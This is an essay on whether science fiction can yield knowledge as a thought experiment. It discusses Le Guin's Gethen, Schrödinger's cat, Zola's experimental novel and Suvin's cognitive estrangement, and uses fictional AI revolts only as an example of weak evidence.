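# Whether science fiction yields knowledge as a thought experiment

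## What would it mean to learn something true from an invented story?

Science fiction is set in a world that differs from the author's own in some invented way that the story treats as explainable, such as a new machine, an altered biology, or a settled planet. Its writers and critics have long described it as a kind of thought experiment. The author changes one thing about the world and follows the consequences, and the reader is supposed to learn something that is also true outside the story. Philosophers since Plato and Aristotle have argued about whether imaginative literature in general can do this. The question about science fiction now has some practical importance, because people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) and people who think the worry is overblown both use imagined futures in their arguments.

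The events of a story never happened, and its author decided how each of them would turn out. A novelist whose robots rebel could have made them obedient instead, whereas a chemist who mixes two liquids cannot choose the colour of the result. It is unclear how a reader could learn anything about real robots, or real people, from the novelist's choice.

### Some definitions

A work of fiction is a story that its author offers for readers to imagine, without vouching that the events took place. Many philosophers similarly define fiction by what readers are meant to do with the text. For Kendall Walton, a work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe, much as a tree stump can stand in for a bear when children play. Fiction can't be defined as false writing, because a physics textbook with mistakes would then count as fiction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019)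 points out. That definition would also exclude a historical novel whose author's guesses all happened to be correct.

A thought experiment is an imagined case that someone works through to answer a question that goes beyond the case. In one of the oldest, the Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies on, there is no edge there, and if it bounces back, something that takes up space must lie beyond the edge. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) uses the spear to show the usual steps (picture a situation, let it run, see what happens, draw a conclusion) and how they can go wrong. A circle has a finite length but no edge, and the universe might be a three-dimensional equivalent.

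Literary cognitivism is the view that fiction can give readers knowledge or understanding of the real world, and that this is part of its value. Anti-cognitivists deny this. The debate has mostly concerned psychologically realistic novels, and Harold, in *Literary Cognitivism*, lists non-realistic writing among the areas that need more study. According to *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), anti-cognitivists doubt the assumption that exposure to the right kind of fiction will obviously yield valuable knowledge of the world and the people in it. Few of them hold that nobody has ever learned anything from a novel.

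AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI systems cause very large harm, including by escaping human control. Stories have long depicted such harm, so AI risk is a good test of what stories can establish.

### Facts that come from outside the story

Some learning from fiction is undisputed. Umberto Eco's *The Name of the Rose* is a murder mystery set in a medieval Italian monastery, and The Kenyon Review's *On Historical Accuracy in Historical Fiction* (2018) retraces how Eco chose the setting. He wanted an English investigator who knew about empirical method, so the story had to take place after the philosopher Roger Bacon's lifetime, in the fourteenth century. He also wanted a corpse upended in a jar of pig's blood, and people slaughter pigs in cold weather. But Michael of Cesena, a real churchman whom Eco wanted in the book, was already in Avignon by December 1327, so the month had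 to be November. In Italy, only the mountains are cold enough in November, so Eco put the monastery there.

A reader can learn a good deal of true history from Eco's novel. But Eco took that history from the historical record, and the reader could have learned it just as well from a textbook. The murders he invented don't make the history true or give anyone a reason to believe it.

A single character can combine borrowed and invented material. Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* is about the fall of Anne Boleyn, the second wife of Henry VIII. Currie and colleagues think a reader can reasonably learn from the novel that Boleyn's accusers tried and executed her for treason, since historical novels normally keep to the major known events. A reader has much less reason to conclude that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel's version of her. The record on her character is ambiguous, and Mantel claims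 a novelist's right to speculate about motive, so a reader who trusts the portrayal would be right only by luck.

Science fiction borrows its science in the same way that Eco borrows his history. For this reason Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, complains that literary cognitivism, as usually worded, is too easy to satisfy. He prefers a stricter version from the philosopher Mitchell Green, on which readers must gain the knowledge at least partly because the work is fictional. The invented part must contribute to what they learn, though they could also have learned it another way.

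Plumer then reads "fictional" as "contrary to fact", which is a problem for science fiction in particular because some of its premises may yet come true. If a premise could, for all anyone knows, really occur, Plumer doubts that any knowledge gained from it is due to its being fictional. That seems too strict. Jules Verne's 1865 story of a voyage to the moon was an invention when he wrote it, and what readers could learn from it then does not depend on what engineers did a century later.

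The philosopher Stacie Friend, writing in the proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics (2023), argues that the facts stories borrow from the real world are essential to the other benefits people claim for fiction. Readers assume by default that a story's world matches the real one except where the work gives them a reason to think otherwise. They assume, for example, that vampires drink ordinary human blood. When the alien Ford Prefect wants six beers just before the Earth is destroyed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, readers understand him by applying human psychology. Friend gives good reasons to doubt that readers keep borrowed and invented material separate. However, the dispute is about the invented material, because only that is puzzling as a source of knowledge.

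### Five things a reader might gain

Suppose the invented part does contribute something. There are at least five things it could be.

To learn something true from an invented story, a reader must form a true belief about the actual world. In Andy Weir's *The Martian*, an astronaut's crewmates leave him on Mars, thinking he is dead. Readers learn from it that a Martian day is slightly longer than one on Earth. They may also come to believe that a Martian storm could topple a rocket, which is false because the air there is far too thin. Both beliefs concern physics that Weir could have looked up. The plot also encourages a belief he could not have looked up, that governments would spend enormous sums to bring one stranded person home. That belief comes from the invented part of the story, but whether it is true depends on real governments.

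A reader could learn a **conditional** from an invented story, meaning a claim of the form "if X, then Y". Ursula K. Le Guin's "The Matter of Seggri" describes a planet with sixteen adult women for every adult man. Borstner and Todorović (2025) remark in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* that this set-up sounds almost exactly like a thought experiment about how people would organise their society given that ratio. Le Guin imagines a society that nearly segregates the sexes. A conditional can be true even if X never happens. For example, it can be true that an unbroken glass would have shattered if someone had dropped it.

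Green finds a longer chain of this kind in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. If a society ran on hedonistic utilitarianism, roughly the doctrine that the best arrangement is whichever produces the most pleasure, its people would lack freedom of thought and expression and have no chance to develop the capacity for critical reflection. Life there would be intolerable to anyone who still had those capacities. Green concludes that such a world would be unacceptable, and that the doctrine is therefore wrong about how to achieve happiness. That last step goes well beyond the claim about what such a society would be like. A reader could agree with Huxley on that claim and still reject Green's verdict on the doctrine.

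An invented story might give us modal knowledge, which is knowledge of what is possible, impossible or necessary. In Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, the inhabitants of the planet Gethen have no fixed sex and change regularly. A reader who had assumed that every society must sort its members into men and women might conclude otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis thought that stories could settle such questions. He found it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar, and wrote that if there could be, "a story could prove it". Plumer replies that he has probably met some, so no story was needed. Plumer's more serious worry is that the people of Gethen may have traits incompatible with human nature, in which case the novel does not reveal a possibility for humans. Knowing that something is possible can also be worth very little, because almost anything is possible in some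 sense, and we can know that a thing could happen while thinking it extremely unlikely.

A reader might gain **understanding** from a story, meaning a grasp of how things fit together that lets a person explain them and work out new cases. Edwin Abbott's *Flatland* is narrated by a square living in a two-dimensional world. When a sphere passes through that world, the square sees a circle that appears, grows, shrinks and vanishes. Nemec (2025), in *Razumem zgodbo*, notes that people have used the book as an introduction to the theory of higher-dimensional spaces, even though its characters are talking polygons. A reader who has followed the square can work out something the sphere does not show directly, which is that a four-dimensional ball passing through our space would look like a solid ball that appears, grows, shrinks and vanishes. Nemec also observes that understanding comes in degrees,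 while knowledge of a single fact does not. One pupil can understand geometry better than another, but it makes little sense to say that one of them knows better that two and two make four.

A story may give readers a sense of what an experience is like. In H. G. Wells's "The Country of the Blind", a sighted man reaches a valley where everyone is blind and never manages to convince them that he has a sense they lack. The reader may get some idea of how it would feel to perceive something plainly and have everyone treat it as a delusion. It is hard to tell whether that idea is accurate without living through something similar, and Harold warns that fiction can produce an illusion of this kind of knowledge.

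These gains are checked in different ways. A reader can decide whether a planet like Gethen is possible without finding one, but a belief about what governments would spend can only be checked against what real governments do. Readers show understanding when they can handle a case that the author left out.

### Finding an idea and having grounds for it

With any of the five, a story might give someone an idea, or it might give them a reason to accept it. Philosophers of science call the first discovery and the second justification, and a source can be excellent for discovery while contributing nothing to justification. For example, a chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream, but the dream isn't evidence for or against it, so the support has to come from the laboratory.

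According to Borstner and Todorović, the philosopher Frank Jackson compared Wells's story with his own thought experiment about Fred, a man who sees two distinct colours where everyone else sees only red. Jackson went on to argue that a complete physical account of the world would leave something out. Whether he was right depends on his argument, not on Wells's story. Borstner and Todorović make a similar point by comparing this to science, where a good scientist may notice a phenomenon in nature but still has to isolate it in the laboratory before drawing conclusions.

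Some cognitivists claim only that fiction helps us discover ideas. The philosopher Robert Stecker, whom Plumer quotes, says the value of fiction lies in "new conceptions or hypotheses which we then can test in the actual world". Anti-cognitivists can accept nearly all of this and use it to argue that literature supplies hypotheses at best and never knowledge. Vidmar challenges that claim in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*. Even if the anti-cognitivists are right, supplying hypotheses is valuable, because someone has to think of a possibility before anyone can test it.

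Believing something also differs from having evidence for it. Currie and colleagues use the example of a horoscope that happens to be right. Its reader gains a true belief but no knowledge, because the belief came from an unreliable process. In their example of a sound inference, you see someone take an umbrella on the way out and conclude that it is raining. You have a reason to think so, even though nobody has told you.

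An observation is evidence for a claim if one would expect to see it more often if the claim were true than if it were false, an idea statisticians make exact with a ratio of probabilities. Umbrellas are evidence of rain because people carry them more often when it rains. A horoscope is not evidence that the reader will meet a tall stranger, because the newspaper prints it whether or not that is about to happen. Even very weak evidence meets this definition, but some things do not. Novelists need conflict, and a novel about a machine that quietly does its job is hard to sell, so they would probably write about rebellious machines whether or not real machines were likely to rebel. The existence of a novel in which an AI system turns on its makers is therefore at best very weak evidence about real machines, though reading it may leave someone much more worried than before.

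Real facts can still limit an author's freedom. Eco had to put his monastery in the mountains because the calendar, the climate and the whereabouts of Michael of Cesena ruled out anywhere else. When facts constrain a plot this tightly, working it out might show the author something he did not put there on purpose. How often science fiction works under such constraints is a separate question.

### One slogan, several claims

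The sentence "science fiction yields knowledge" covers several claims, and a single work can support some of them but not others. *Fail Safe*, a 1964 film on the border between thriller and science fiction, shows safeguards failing to prevent an accidental American nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Currie and colleagues argue that if the film had represented those safeguards fairly, viewers would have had reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had supposed. It is widely accepted that the film did not, and that its disaster depends on getting the real procedures wrong. A viewer who believed an attack could happen that way came away with a false belief.

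The film may have been right about something else. Currie and colleagues mention the defence that it vividly conveys a conditional, that if the system does fail, the results will be terrible. This defence needs only the plausible further thought that some failure could happen. An official who saw *Fail Safe*, checked the real procedures and found them sound would also have gained something, because the film's scenario, though wrong, led to the discovery. But none of this gives the probability of a disaster. Similarly, someone could accept that an AI system might escape human control as it does in some novel, and even that the consequences would be much as the novelist describes, without having learned from the novel how likely any of it is.

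## What did writers mean by calling science fiction a thought experiment?

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Le Guin's (1976) *Introduction to The Left Hand of Darkness*, which she wrote for a new edition of her 1969 novel. Newspapers and conferences had been asking her what the future would be like, and she spends much of the introduction refusing to tell them.

Le Guin begins with the usual definition of science fiction as extrapolation, in which the writer extends a present trend into the future to say what will happen. She compares this to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to predict what small doses will do to people over many years. The mice nearly always get cancer. Strictly extrapolative stories, she says, end up somewhere between the loss of human liberty and the end of life on Earth. The Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study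 of what would happen if population and industry kept expanding, reaches about the same conclusion. She finds this both depressing and simplistic. A writer who increases one quantity and lets nothing else change in response has more or less chosen the ending in advance.

Ursula K. Le Guin says that her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness* is not extrapolative, and that readers can take it as a thought experiment if they like. In such an experiment, the writer supposes something and sees what happens. In her examples, Mary Shelley supposes that a young doctor makes a human being in his laboratory, and Philip K. Dick supposes that the Allies lost the Second World War. Dick's premise can't be a forecast, because his novel appeared in 1962 and the Allies had won in 1945.

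So far Le Guin is offering conditionals. But she then says that physicists use thought experiments "to describe reality, the present world", and that science fiction is likewise descriptive, not predictive. In making the people of her planet Gethen androgynous, she is observing that "at certain odd times of day in certain weathers, we already are", not predicting or recommending that we become so.

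By the end of the introduction, Le Guin is calling all fiction metaphor, and she says she would not have written the novel if she could have said the same thing without metaphor. This fits badly with her earlier comparison of the novel to a thought experiment. Lucretius could state in one sentence what he thought he had shown with his spear, but Le Guin thinks it is very hard to say just what a reader has learned from a good novel. That makes the result of the experiment difficult to check.

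### What Schrödinger's cat was for

Le Guin's example from physics is Erwin Schrödinger's cat, which she says "goes to show" that the future cannot be predicted on the quantum level, though Schrödinger used the cat for a different purpose.

Quantum mechanics gives only a probability that a radioactive atom will decay within the next hour. Physicists calculate this probability from a wave function, a mathematical object that gives the chance of each possible measurement result. In 1935 they disagreed about what the wave function implies about the atom before anyone measures it. One view was that the atom's state really is blurred, partly decayed and partly not. Schrödinger attacked this view in the paper that Trimmer (1980) translated as *The Present Situation in Quantum Mechanics*.

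Schrödinger wrote that blurring inside a nucleus bothers nobody, so he imagined a case where it would spread to something large. A cat sits in a steel chamber with so little radioactive material that in an hour one atom may decay or, with equal probability, none will. If one does, a Geiger counter releases a hammer that smashes a flask of poison. After an hour, the wave function of the whole system contains the living and the dead cat in equal parts, but anyone who opens the chamber will find the cat either alive or dead. Schrödinger concluded that we can't naively accept the blurred model as a picture of reality. According to Physics World's *The cat that never dies*, Einstein had sent him a similar case that year about a pile of gunpowder that might or might not explode.

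Unpredictability is a premise of Schrödinger's cat, introduced with the radioactive material, and not the conclusion, as Le Guin takes it to be. She was right that the experiment is not a forecast and that it concerns how to describe what is there now. The correct reading supports her slogan better than her own reading does.

The comparison with Schrödinger also creates a difficulty for Le Guin. His mixture of living and dead cat follows from the equations of quantum mechanics, so any physicist who accepted his set-up had to accept that result. Le Guin had no equations for Gethen and had to decide for herself what would happen there.

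### What the experiment on Gethen found

In *Is Gender Necessary?* (1976), Le Guin called her fictional Gethenians a thought experiment in the tradition of Einstein and Schrödinger. "There is no elevator, no cat, no box," she wrote, in a passage that the critic Fredric Jameson quotes in *World Reduction in Le Guin* (1975). Gethenians have no sex and no sexual desire for about three weeks of each month. Each person then becomes male or female for a few days, called "kemmer", and someone who has borne one child may later father another.

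Le Guin said she had eliminated gender to find out what was left, which would presumably be simply human. She reported three results. Gethen has killings and feuds but no war. Its people have had machines for thousands of years without exploiting the planet or each other as we do. Sex is confined to kemmer, so it is not present throughout social life. She concluded from this that if real men and women were genuinely equal in their social roles, we would still have problems, but the central one would probably not be exploitation.

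The result about war is weak by the ordinary standards of an experiment. Gethen is in an ice age, and an investigator in the novel suggests that its people may "use up their fighting spirit fighting the cold." Le Guin changed the climate as well as the sexes, and either change could explain the peace, so the climate is what experimenters call a confound. Her later story "The Matter of Seggri", in which there are sixteen women to every man, comes closer to changing only one thing.

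Jameson shows that Le Guin removed much more than gender. Gethen has no other mammals and no social insects. It has had electric engines, radios and power looms for millennia, but no industrial revolution and, as he reads the book, no capitalism. He calls this technique **world reduction**, building an imaginary world by cutting things out of the real one. He regards it as a third method alongside extrapolation and analogy, the two that the critic Darko Suvin had described. Physicists also cut things out when they ignore air resistance, but they know roughly how much difference the air would have made. Nobody knows how much difference removing capitalism would make, so our only reason to believe that electricity would leave a feudal society almost unchanged for thousands of years, as it does on Gethen, is that Le Guin wrote it that way.

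The premise itself also had gaps. In a footnote, Jameson mentions two that the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem had pointed out. Lovers would need to enter kemmer at the same time, and something would have to determine whether they kept the same sexes from month to month. Both would affect how Gethenians form couples, which matters a good deal in an experiment about sex and society.

In the late 1980s Le Guin republished the essay as "Is Gender Necessary? Redux", with new comments alongside the old text. In 1976 she had defended calling every Gethenian "he", but she now thought the pronoun had shaped her own thinking while she wrote. She regretted having needlessly made the Gethenians heterosexual, and she withdrew her earlier claim that gender was not the book's real subject. She had also conceded in the original essay that the results would "probably" be quite different if someone else repeated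 the experiment, or if she did so herself seven years later, and in the new version she changed that word to "certainly".

### The author writes the result

Le Guin's concession gives us reason to doubt how much we can learn from Gethen, just as we would doubt how much we could learn about chemicals from results that changed with the chemist. She wrote both the set-up and the outcome, so the outcome may show only what she believed about men, women and war.

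Zola ran into this problem with realistic fiction around 1880, in *The Experimental Novel*. He took his account of experiment from the physiologist Claude Bernard, and said he would often need only to replace Bernard's word "doctor" with "novelist". For Bernard, an observer records what nature presents, while an experimenter changes the conditions to see what follows. Zola's example is Baron Hulot, the ageing womaniser in Balzac's *Cousine Bette*. Balzac had observed the damage such a man does to his family. He then put Hulot through a series of trials to show how the passion works, and Zola says the novel is simply the report of that experiment.

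But Zola also quotes the rest of Bernard's rule, which is that once the experiment has produced its result, the experimenter must become an observer again and record it without any preconceived idea. Balzac could not do this, because there was no Hulot to observe. The critic Ferdinand Brunetière made the same point at the time about Coupeau, the roofer in Zola's *L'Assommoir* who drinks himself to death. He wrote that to experiment on Coupeau, you would have to get hold of a real one, lock him up, make him drunk every day on measured doses, and eventually dissect him.

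Zola's defence is that the novelist changes the circumstances without departing from the laws of nature, and that those laws determine what the characters do. But he admits that nobody yet knows how to break the passions down as a chemist breaks down a compound. Without known laws, Balzac had to rely on his own sense of what a man like Hulot would do. He had watched a great many people, so that sense may have been excellent, but writing the novel did not test it.

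Schrödinger also wrote both the set-up and the result of his thought experiment, so a novelist's doing the same can't be the whole problem. His cat paper, in Trimmer's translation, opens by describing the ideal model in classical physics. The physicist makes some arbitrary assumptions at the start and then calculates without adding any more. If the model later disagrees with experience, the fault must lie in those assumptions. But a novelist can make a new arbitrary choice on every page, so when a reader finds the ending unconvincing, it is often impossible to tell whether the fault lies in the premise or in one of many later choices.

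In *Ursula K. Le Guin, The Left Hand of Darkness*, the critic John Pistelli argues that those decisions favored the society Le Guin prefers. He says she "stacks the deck" by giving the planet the climate most likely to sustain it. He also thinks she treats some stereotypes as universal, such as the idea that the female principle is free of dogma and violence. As counterexamples, he cites the nuns who taught him and the mothers of Sparta, who supposedly told their sons to come home with their shields or on them. Pistelli still admires the book, and thinks its two main characters are complex enough to keep it from being a sermon.

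### Promising a prediction

In 1948 a reader named Hoen sent *Astounding Science Fiction* a letter reviewing its November 1949 issue, which did not exist yet. According to *Science fiction predicts the future* (*Asimov's*, 2026), the editor, John W. Campbell, thought it would be a good joke to collect the stories Hoen had "reviewed". Most of the forecast came true because Campbell had read it and, as editor, could get the stories for the issue.

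Campbell otherwise took prediction seriously. He wrote in 1947 that a good scientific theory predicts phenomena nobody has seen yet, and that science fiction tries to do the same for human societies as well as machines. He wanted his writers to make an honest attempt to extrapolate from what was known. In letters from 1939 that the publisher Baen has put online, he praises the "consistency and logic" of "If This Goes On—", a story by the young Robert Heinlein, and defends it against Heinlein's suspicion that it was hack work. Le Guin later summed up extrapolation in almost the same words as the story's title.

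We can tell whether a prediction has failed only if the writer said what would happen and by when. H. G. Wells tried to do this in *Anticipations*, a non-fiction book of 1901. James Gunn, in *The Man Who Invented Tomorrow*, credits him with foreseeing suburbs, traffic jams and something like the tank. Wells also put the first successful aeroplane "very probably before 1950", which Gunn counts as a miss because the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Strictly speaking Wells was right, but only because his wording allowed any date before 1950, and novelists rarely commit themselves even that far.

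The most famous success of Campbell's magazine was "Deadline", a 1944 story by Cleve Cartmill that described a uranium bomb closely enough to bring military investigators to Campbell's office. Cartmill and Campbell had taken the physics from papers published before wartime secrecy began. Readers could have learned from the story that such a bomb might work, but the grounds for believing it came from the physicists, much as Eco's history came from the historical record. Judging the magazine's record of prediction would also require counting the stories whose inventions never arrived.

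### Promising a conditional

Wells treated his novels differently from *Anticipations*. In a new preface to *The War in the Air*, Wells (1921) called his futurist stories "fantasias of possibility", which take some developing possibility and work out its broad consequences. He had written the book in 1907, before Blériot flew across the Channel. He says its main idea is how flight will change war, not that people will fly. He argues that war will no longer be fought along fronts but will spread over whole areas, doing far more damage and settling much less, so that it ends in social collapse instead of victory.

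Wells thought the years since 1907 had strengthened this thesis, but they supported it less than he believed. The war of 1914–18 had an unusually fixed front in France and ended in a victory. Russia, which Wells had recently visited, did collapse, but aircraft had little to do with it. The bombing of cities in the Second World War fits the first half of his claim much better, though that war also ended in victory. Wells's conditional could at least be checked because flying machines arrived, whereas nobody will be able to check Gethen that way.

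Wells also held that a fantastic story should contain one impossible thing and no other marvels. We can wonder what we would do if a pig came flying over a hedge, he explained, but nobody would care if the hedges and houses were flying as well: "Nothing remains interesting if anything can happen." Like an experimental control, the rule holds most of the world fixed, which makes consequences easier to trace. But Wells's reasons, as Gunn quotes them, were to keep readers interested and to trick them into accepting the premise before they had thought about it, whereas an experimenter would want them to think about it first.

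Heinlein (1947), in *On the Writing of Speculative Fiction*, set stricter terms. The writer asks "what would happen if", extrapolates from accepted science and established facts to a new situation, and tells how people cope with the problems it creates. The story must not violate any established fact, and if it needs a new theory, that theory must explain the known facts as well as the one it replaces. For Heinlein, a story fails if you can change the costumes back to the present, cut out the blaster guns and still have a straight adventure story, because it didn't need its premise. He did not want to go as far as Theodore Sturgeon, who counted a story as science fiction only if it could not exist without its scientific element. In a later essay at the Library of America, Heinlein objects that this would exclude much of Sturgeon's own best work.

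The editor and critic Judith Merril came closest to describing a procedure. In her 1966 essay "What Do You Mean: Science? Fiction?", she defined speculative fiction by its use of scientific method, which for her meant observation, hypothesis and experiment. The writer introduces a set of changes into a background of known facts, and the characters' responses reveal something about the changes, the characters, or both. This is quite close to Zola's method, and Brunetière's objection applies again, because the writer also invents the characters' responses. But Merril called it experimentation on paper, a more modest claim than Zola's claim to scientific knowledge of man.

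Lem accepted roughly this standard and thought science fiction rarely met it. He called one of his essays "Science Fiction: A Hopeless Case—with Exceptions", and the main exception was Philip K. Dick. He complained that most writers use a scientific idea as scenery for a plot borrowed from adventure stories or fairy tales, and never think the idea through. In his two questions about kemmer, he makes the same complaint about a single idea.

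A conditional fails if the consequence does not follow from the premise. The author may have misunderstood people or physics, or something in the story other than the premise, like Gethen's ice, may be producing the outcome. A reader can sometimes find such a fault by argument alone, as Lem did.

### Promising a description of the present

If science fiction describes the present, as Le Guin claimed, we can check it today, and it fails when the present isn't like that. But her remark about odd times of day and certain weathers is so hedged that it could hardly be false. Pistelli finds a more definite idea in the novel, that aggression belongs to a male principle, and this could be wrong. His examples of nuns and Spartan mothers count against it, although a few examples can't refute a claim about averages.

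Jameson's conclusion is also about the present. He suggests that the novel's deepest subject may be our inability to imagine a utopia at all. His evidence is that Karhide, a kingdom where nothing had changed for thousands of years, begins to change as soon as the story starts. If he is right, Le Guin ran into this inability herself, in a way she may not have planned. A simpler explanation is that Karhide had to change because a novel needs events.

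Ted Chiang makes a more limited claim. He has said in interviews that science fiction suits philosophical questions, and that philosophers' thought experiments often sound a lot like science fiction. In his 2002 story "Liking What You See: A Documentary", a harmless, reversible treatment stops people from noticing whether a face is beautiful. A college is about to vote on requiring it for all students, and most of the story is people arguing for and against. Chiang decides how the vote goes, but readers can assess the arguments without trusting that it would go that way, and many of the arguments are about how people already treat good looks. A story like this would fail if the arguments were bad, or if readers took a side because they liked the person speaking.

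## What does "cognitive" mean in Suvin's cognitive estrangement?

Le Guin said that science fiction describes the present, but her introduction doesn't explain how reading about an invented planet helps a reader understand this one. In the same decade, the critic Darko Suvin proposed a mechanism, and scholars of the genre have argued about it ever since. Canavan (2016) notes in *The Suvin Event*, an introduction to a reissue of Suvin's main book, that even Suvin's opponents mostly argue in his terms.

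Suvin calls science fiction the literature of **cognitive estrangement**. In *Estrangement and Cognition*, Suvin (1972) writes that the genre's "necessary and sufficient conditions are the presence and interaction of estrangement and cognition", and that its main device is an imagined setting different from the author's surroundings. He kept this definition in his 1979 book *Metamorphoses of Science Fiction*. Estrangement separates the genre from the realistic novel, and cognition from myth, fairy tale and fantasy. As Suvin explains the term, "cognition" implies rather less than that science fiction gives knowledge, though the word's ordinary connection with knowing seems to suggest that it does.

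### Estrangement and the novum

The idea of estrangement came from the Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky, who argued in 1917 that art makes familiar things strange so that people notice them again. The playwright Bertolt Brecht gave it a social purpose. He wanted audiences to recognise what they saw on stage and still find it unfamiliar, so that they would stop taking it for granted. Brecht's model was Galileo, who watched a swinging chandelier as if its movement surprised him, and so worked out the rule behind it.

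The example gives Brecht only limited support. Galileo concluded that a pendulum takes the same time over a wide swing as over a narrow one, which is nearly true for small swings but false for large ones. His surprise at the chandelier led him to a good question, but other people had to measure pendulums carefully to find where his answer failed.

Brecht made ordinary life strange by the way he staged it. In science fiction, according to Suvin, a **novum** makes the world of the story itself strange. He took the term, Latin for "new thing", from the philosopher Ernst Bloch. A novum can be as small as one invention or as large as a whole society. In *Science Fiction and the Novum*, Suvin (1977) requires it to be "totalizing", so it must change the whole world of the tale, or at least the parts that matter most. The gadgets in a James Bond story don't qualify, because they don't determine how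 the story works. Heinlein's test, whether the story would survive a change of costume, rules out much the same books.

### What cognition has to do

Suvin says the novum must also be validated by "cognitive logic", though the science need not be right. His "cognition" is closer to the German *Wissenschaft*, which covers history, anthropology and linguistics as well as physics, and he thinks all the better science fiction has been based on the human sciences. The word also describes an attitude. A cognitive story reflects "on" reality as well as reflecting it, and at its best it combines trust in reason with methodical doubt.

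Suvin admits that nobody can test a novum in a laboratory or by observing nature. A writer can instead develop it against the background of what people already know, or "at the very least as a 'mental experiment'" that follows accepted scientific logic. He considers the second option theoretically crucial.

Suvin distinguishes "real" possibility, meaning what is possible in the author's world or according to the science of the day, from "ideal" possibility, which requires only that the premises and consequences don't contradict themselves. Near-future stories and "hard" science fiction have to meet the first standard. All science fiction has to meet the second, without appealing to the supernatural. A tale about an omnipotent being fails the second standard, he says, because we can ask whether the being could create a stone too heavy for it to lift.

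Avoiding contradiction is a weak requirement for an experiment. A peaceful Gethen and a Gethen with regular wars are both free of contradiction, so Le Guin still had to choose between them.

Suvin uses the standard to criticise particular books. In *The Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, a chemical turns the respectable Jekyll into the vicious Hyde. Later batches fail because they lack an unknown impurity in the original, and Hyde starts returning without the chemical, through desire and habit. Suvin says Stevenson is cheating, since he brings in chemistry for readers who would not accept a plain moral allegory and drops it when it gets in the way. A folktale involves less pretence in this respect, because it doesn't present a flying carpet as plausible.

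### There and back again, in a play about robots

Suvin calls the mechanism a "feedback oscillation". Readers first use what they know about their own world to make sense of the strange one, then return to their own world and see it afresh. He says that in a realistic novel Madame Bovary's adultery stands for adultery, while in science fiction a change in the rules of reality stands for a change in the rules of society, and readers come to see their own society's norms as changeable. Suvin finds this in Wells's "The Country of the Blind", whose lesson he takes to be that "whoever thinks his valley is the world is blind."

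Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* shows how this might work with an artificial mind. Čapek introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and Suvin's book ends with a long chapter praising him. In the play, an island factory makes workers out of a synthetic living substance. They can think and remember, but they want nothing. The general manager, Domin, tells a visitor, Helena Glory, that the engineer who designed them left out everything a worker doesn't need, such as feeling happy or playing the violin. Helena mistakes Domin's secretary, a robot, for a human, and then mistakes the human directors for robots. The robots eventually revolt and spare only one man, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

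To see why the whole world buys these robots, the audience has to apply what it knows about wages and factories and realize that a worker who wants nothing is cheap. Turning from the play back to real factories, somebody in the audience may wonder how much of a human worker the employer has any use for, beyond the part that does the work. Treating people this way had perhaps looked like a fact of life, but after watching Domin explain it as an engineering decision, the spectator may see it as something that people chose and could have chosen differently.

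The last step doesn't follow from the play. An engineer designed Čapek's robots, but no one person designed industrial labour. The play may well have led the spectator to ask whether an economy could do without that labour, but the answer depends on economics and history.

On this reading, *R.U.R.* uses its robots to show us the workers of 1920, and it also tells us nothing about artificial minds. Critics have read later robot stories in the same way. Alessandro Portelli, quoted on the website Moonspeaker, wrote in 1980 that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep his fictional robots safe and obedient, are "a strategy for controlling productive labour". Suvin's theory was not designed to answer whether real machines would obey such rules.

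### Is it enough to sound rational?

Asimov's 1956 story "The Dying Night" is a murder mystery whose solution depends on Mercury always keeping the same side towards the sun. Astronomers believed this at the time, but in 1965 they found it was false. The story is still science fiction, so a novum does not have to agree with current science.

In 2000, the critic Carl Freedman proposed a fix for Suvin's definition, arguing that what matters is "the attitude of the text itself" towards its strange events. He called the result the **cognition effect**. The story has to present its world as one that reason could explain, whether or not the explanation is good. Bartolotta (2022), in *Beyond Suvin*, describes the change as freeing the definition from standards outside literature. Canavan replies that Suvin meant this all along. Some of Suvin's writing supports Canavan, since it says that a tale's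 credibility doesn't depend on its particular scientific rationale, but other passages tie the genre more closely to actual science.

Freedman's version works better for classifying books but worse for someone hoping to learn from them, because a text can sound reasonable even when its reasoning is bad.

In *Cognition as Ideology*, the novelist and critic China Miéville (2009) pressed this point against both of them. If the science is often nonsense, something else must be persuading the reader. According to a review in Strange Horizons, Miéville argues that readers and writers give science a kind of charismatic authority, the sociologist Max Weber's term for the power a person has over followers who see him as exceptional. Science fiction authors borrow that authority by writing confidently in scientific language. Miéville therefore says that science fiction's claimed basis in science and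 reason is really "capitalist science's bullshit about itself". In a passage that Hall (2013) quotes in *The Ambivalence of Science Fiction*, he adds that two world wars in which science was used for mass slaughter should have made Marxist critics more careful about treating rationalism as automatically progressive.

Miéville seems right about persuasion. Most readers can't check the physics in a novel, so they either trust the author or stop caring. Suvin himself described the anti-gravity metal in Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* as a "plausibility-validating" device, which comes close to saying it is there to win the reader's consent. But Miéville's larger claim, that the scientific outlook in these books is capitalism's justification of itself, needs more support than bad physics in novels. And some stories, such as Chiang's "Liking What You See", require little trust. In an undergraduate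 thesis, Hall takes a middle position that seems sensible: a story can borrow the authority of science and use it to question that authority.

Williams (2016) reports in *Weird counsels* that Freedman accepted the charge in a 2015 book on Miéville's novels. Freedman replied that literature was never going to provide objective knowledge, but that it can provide knowledge of lived experience, of how it feels to be in the world and particularly under capitalism. This may be true, but it is a large concession, because realistic novels also convey how life feels, so "cognitive" no longer distinguishes science fiction from them. This kind of knowledge is also the hardest for a reader to check.

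Williams also complains that Miéville's admirers judge his fiction by critical standards he helped to set, and that Miéville therefore has a good deal of charismatic authority himself.

### Ships that go faster than light

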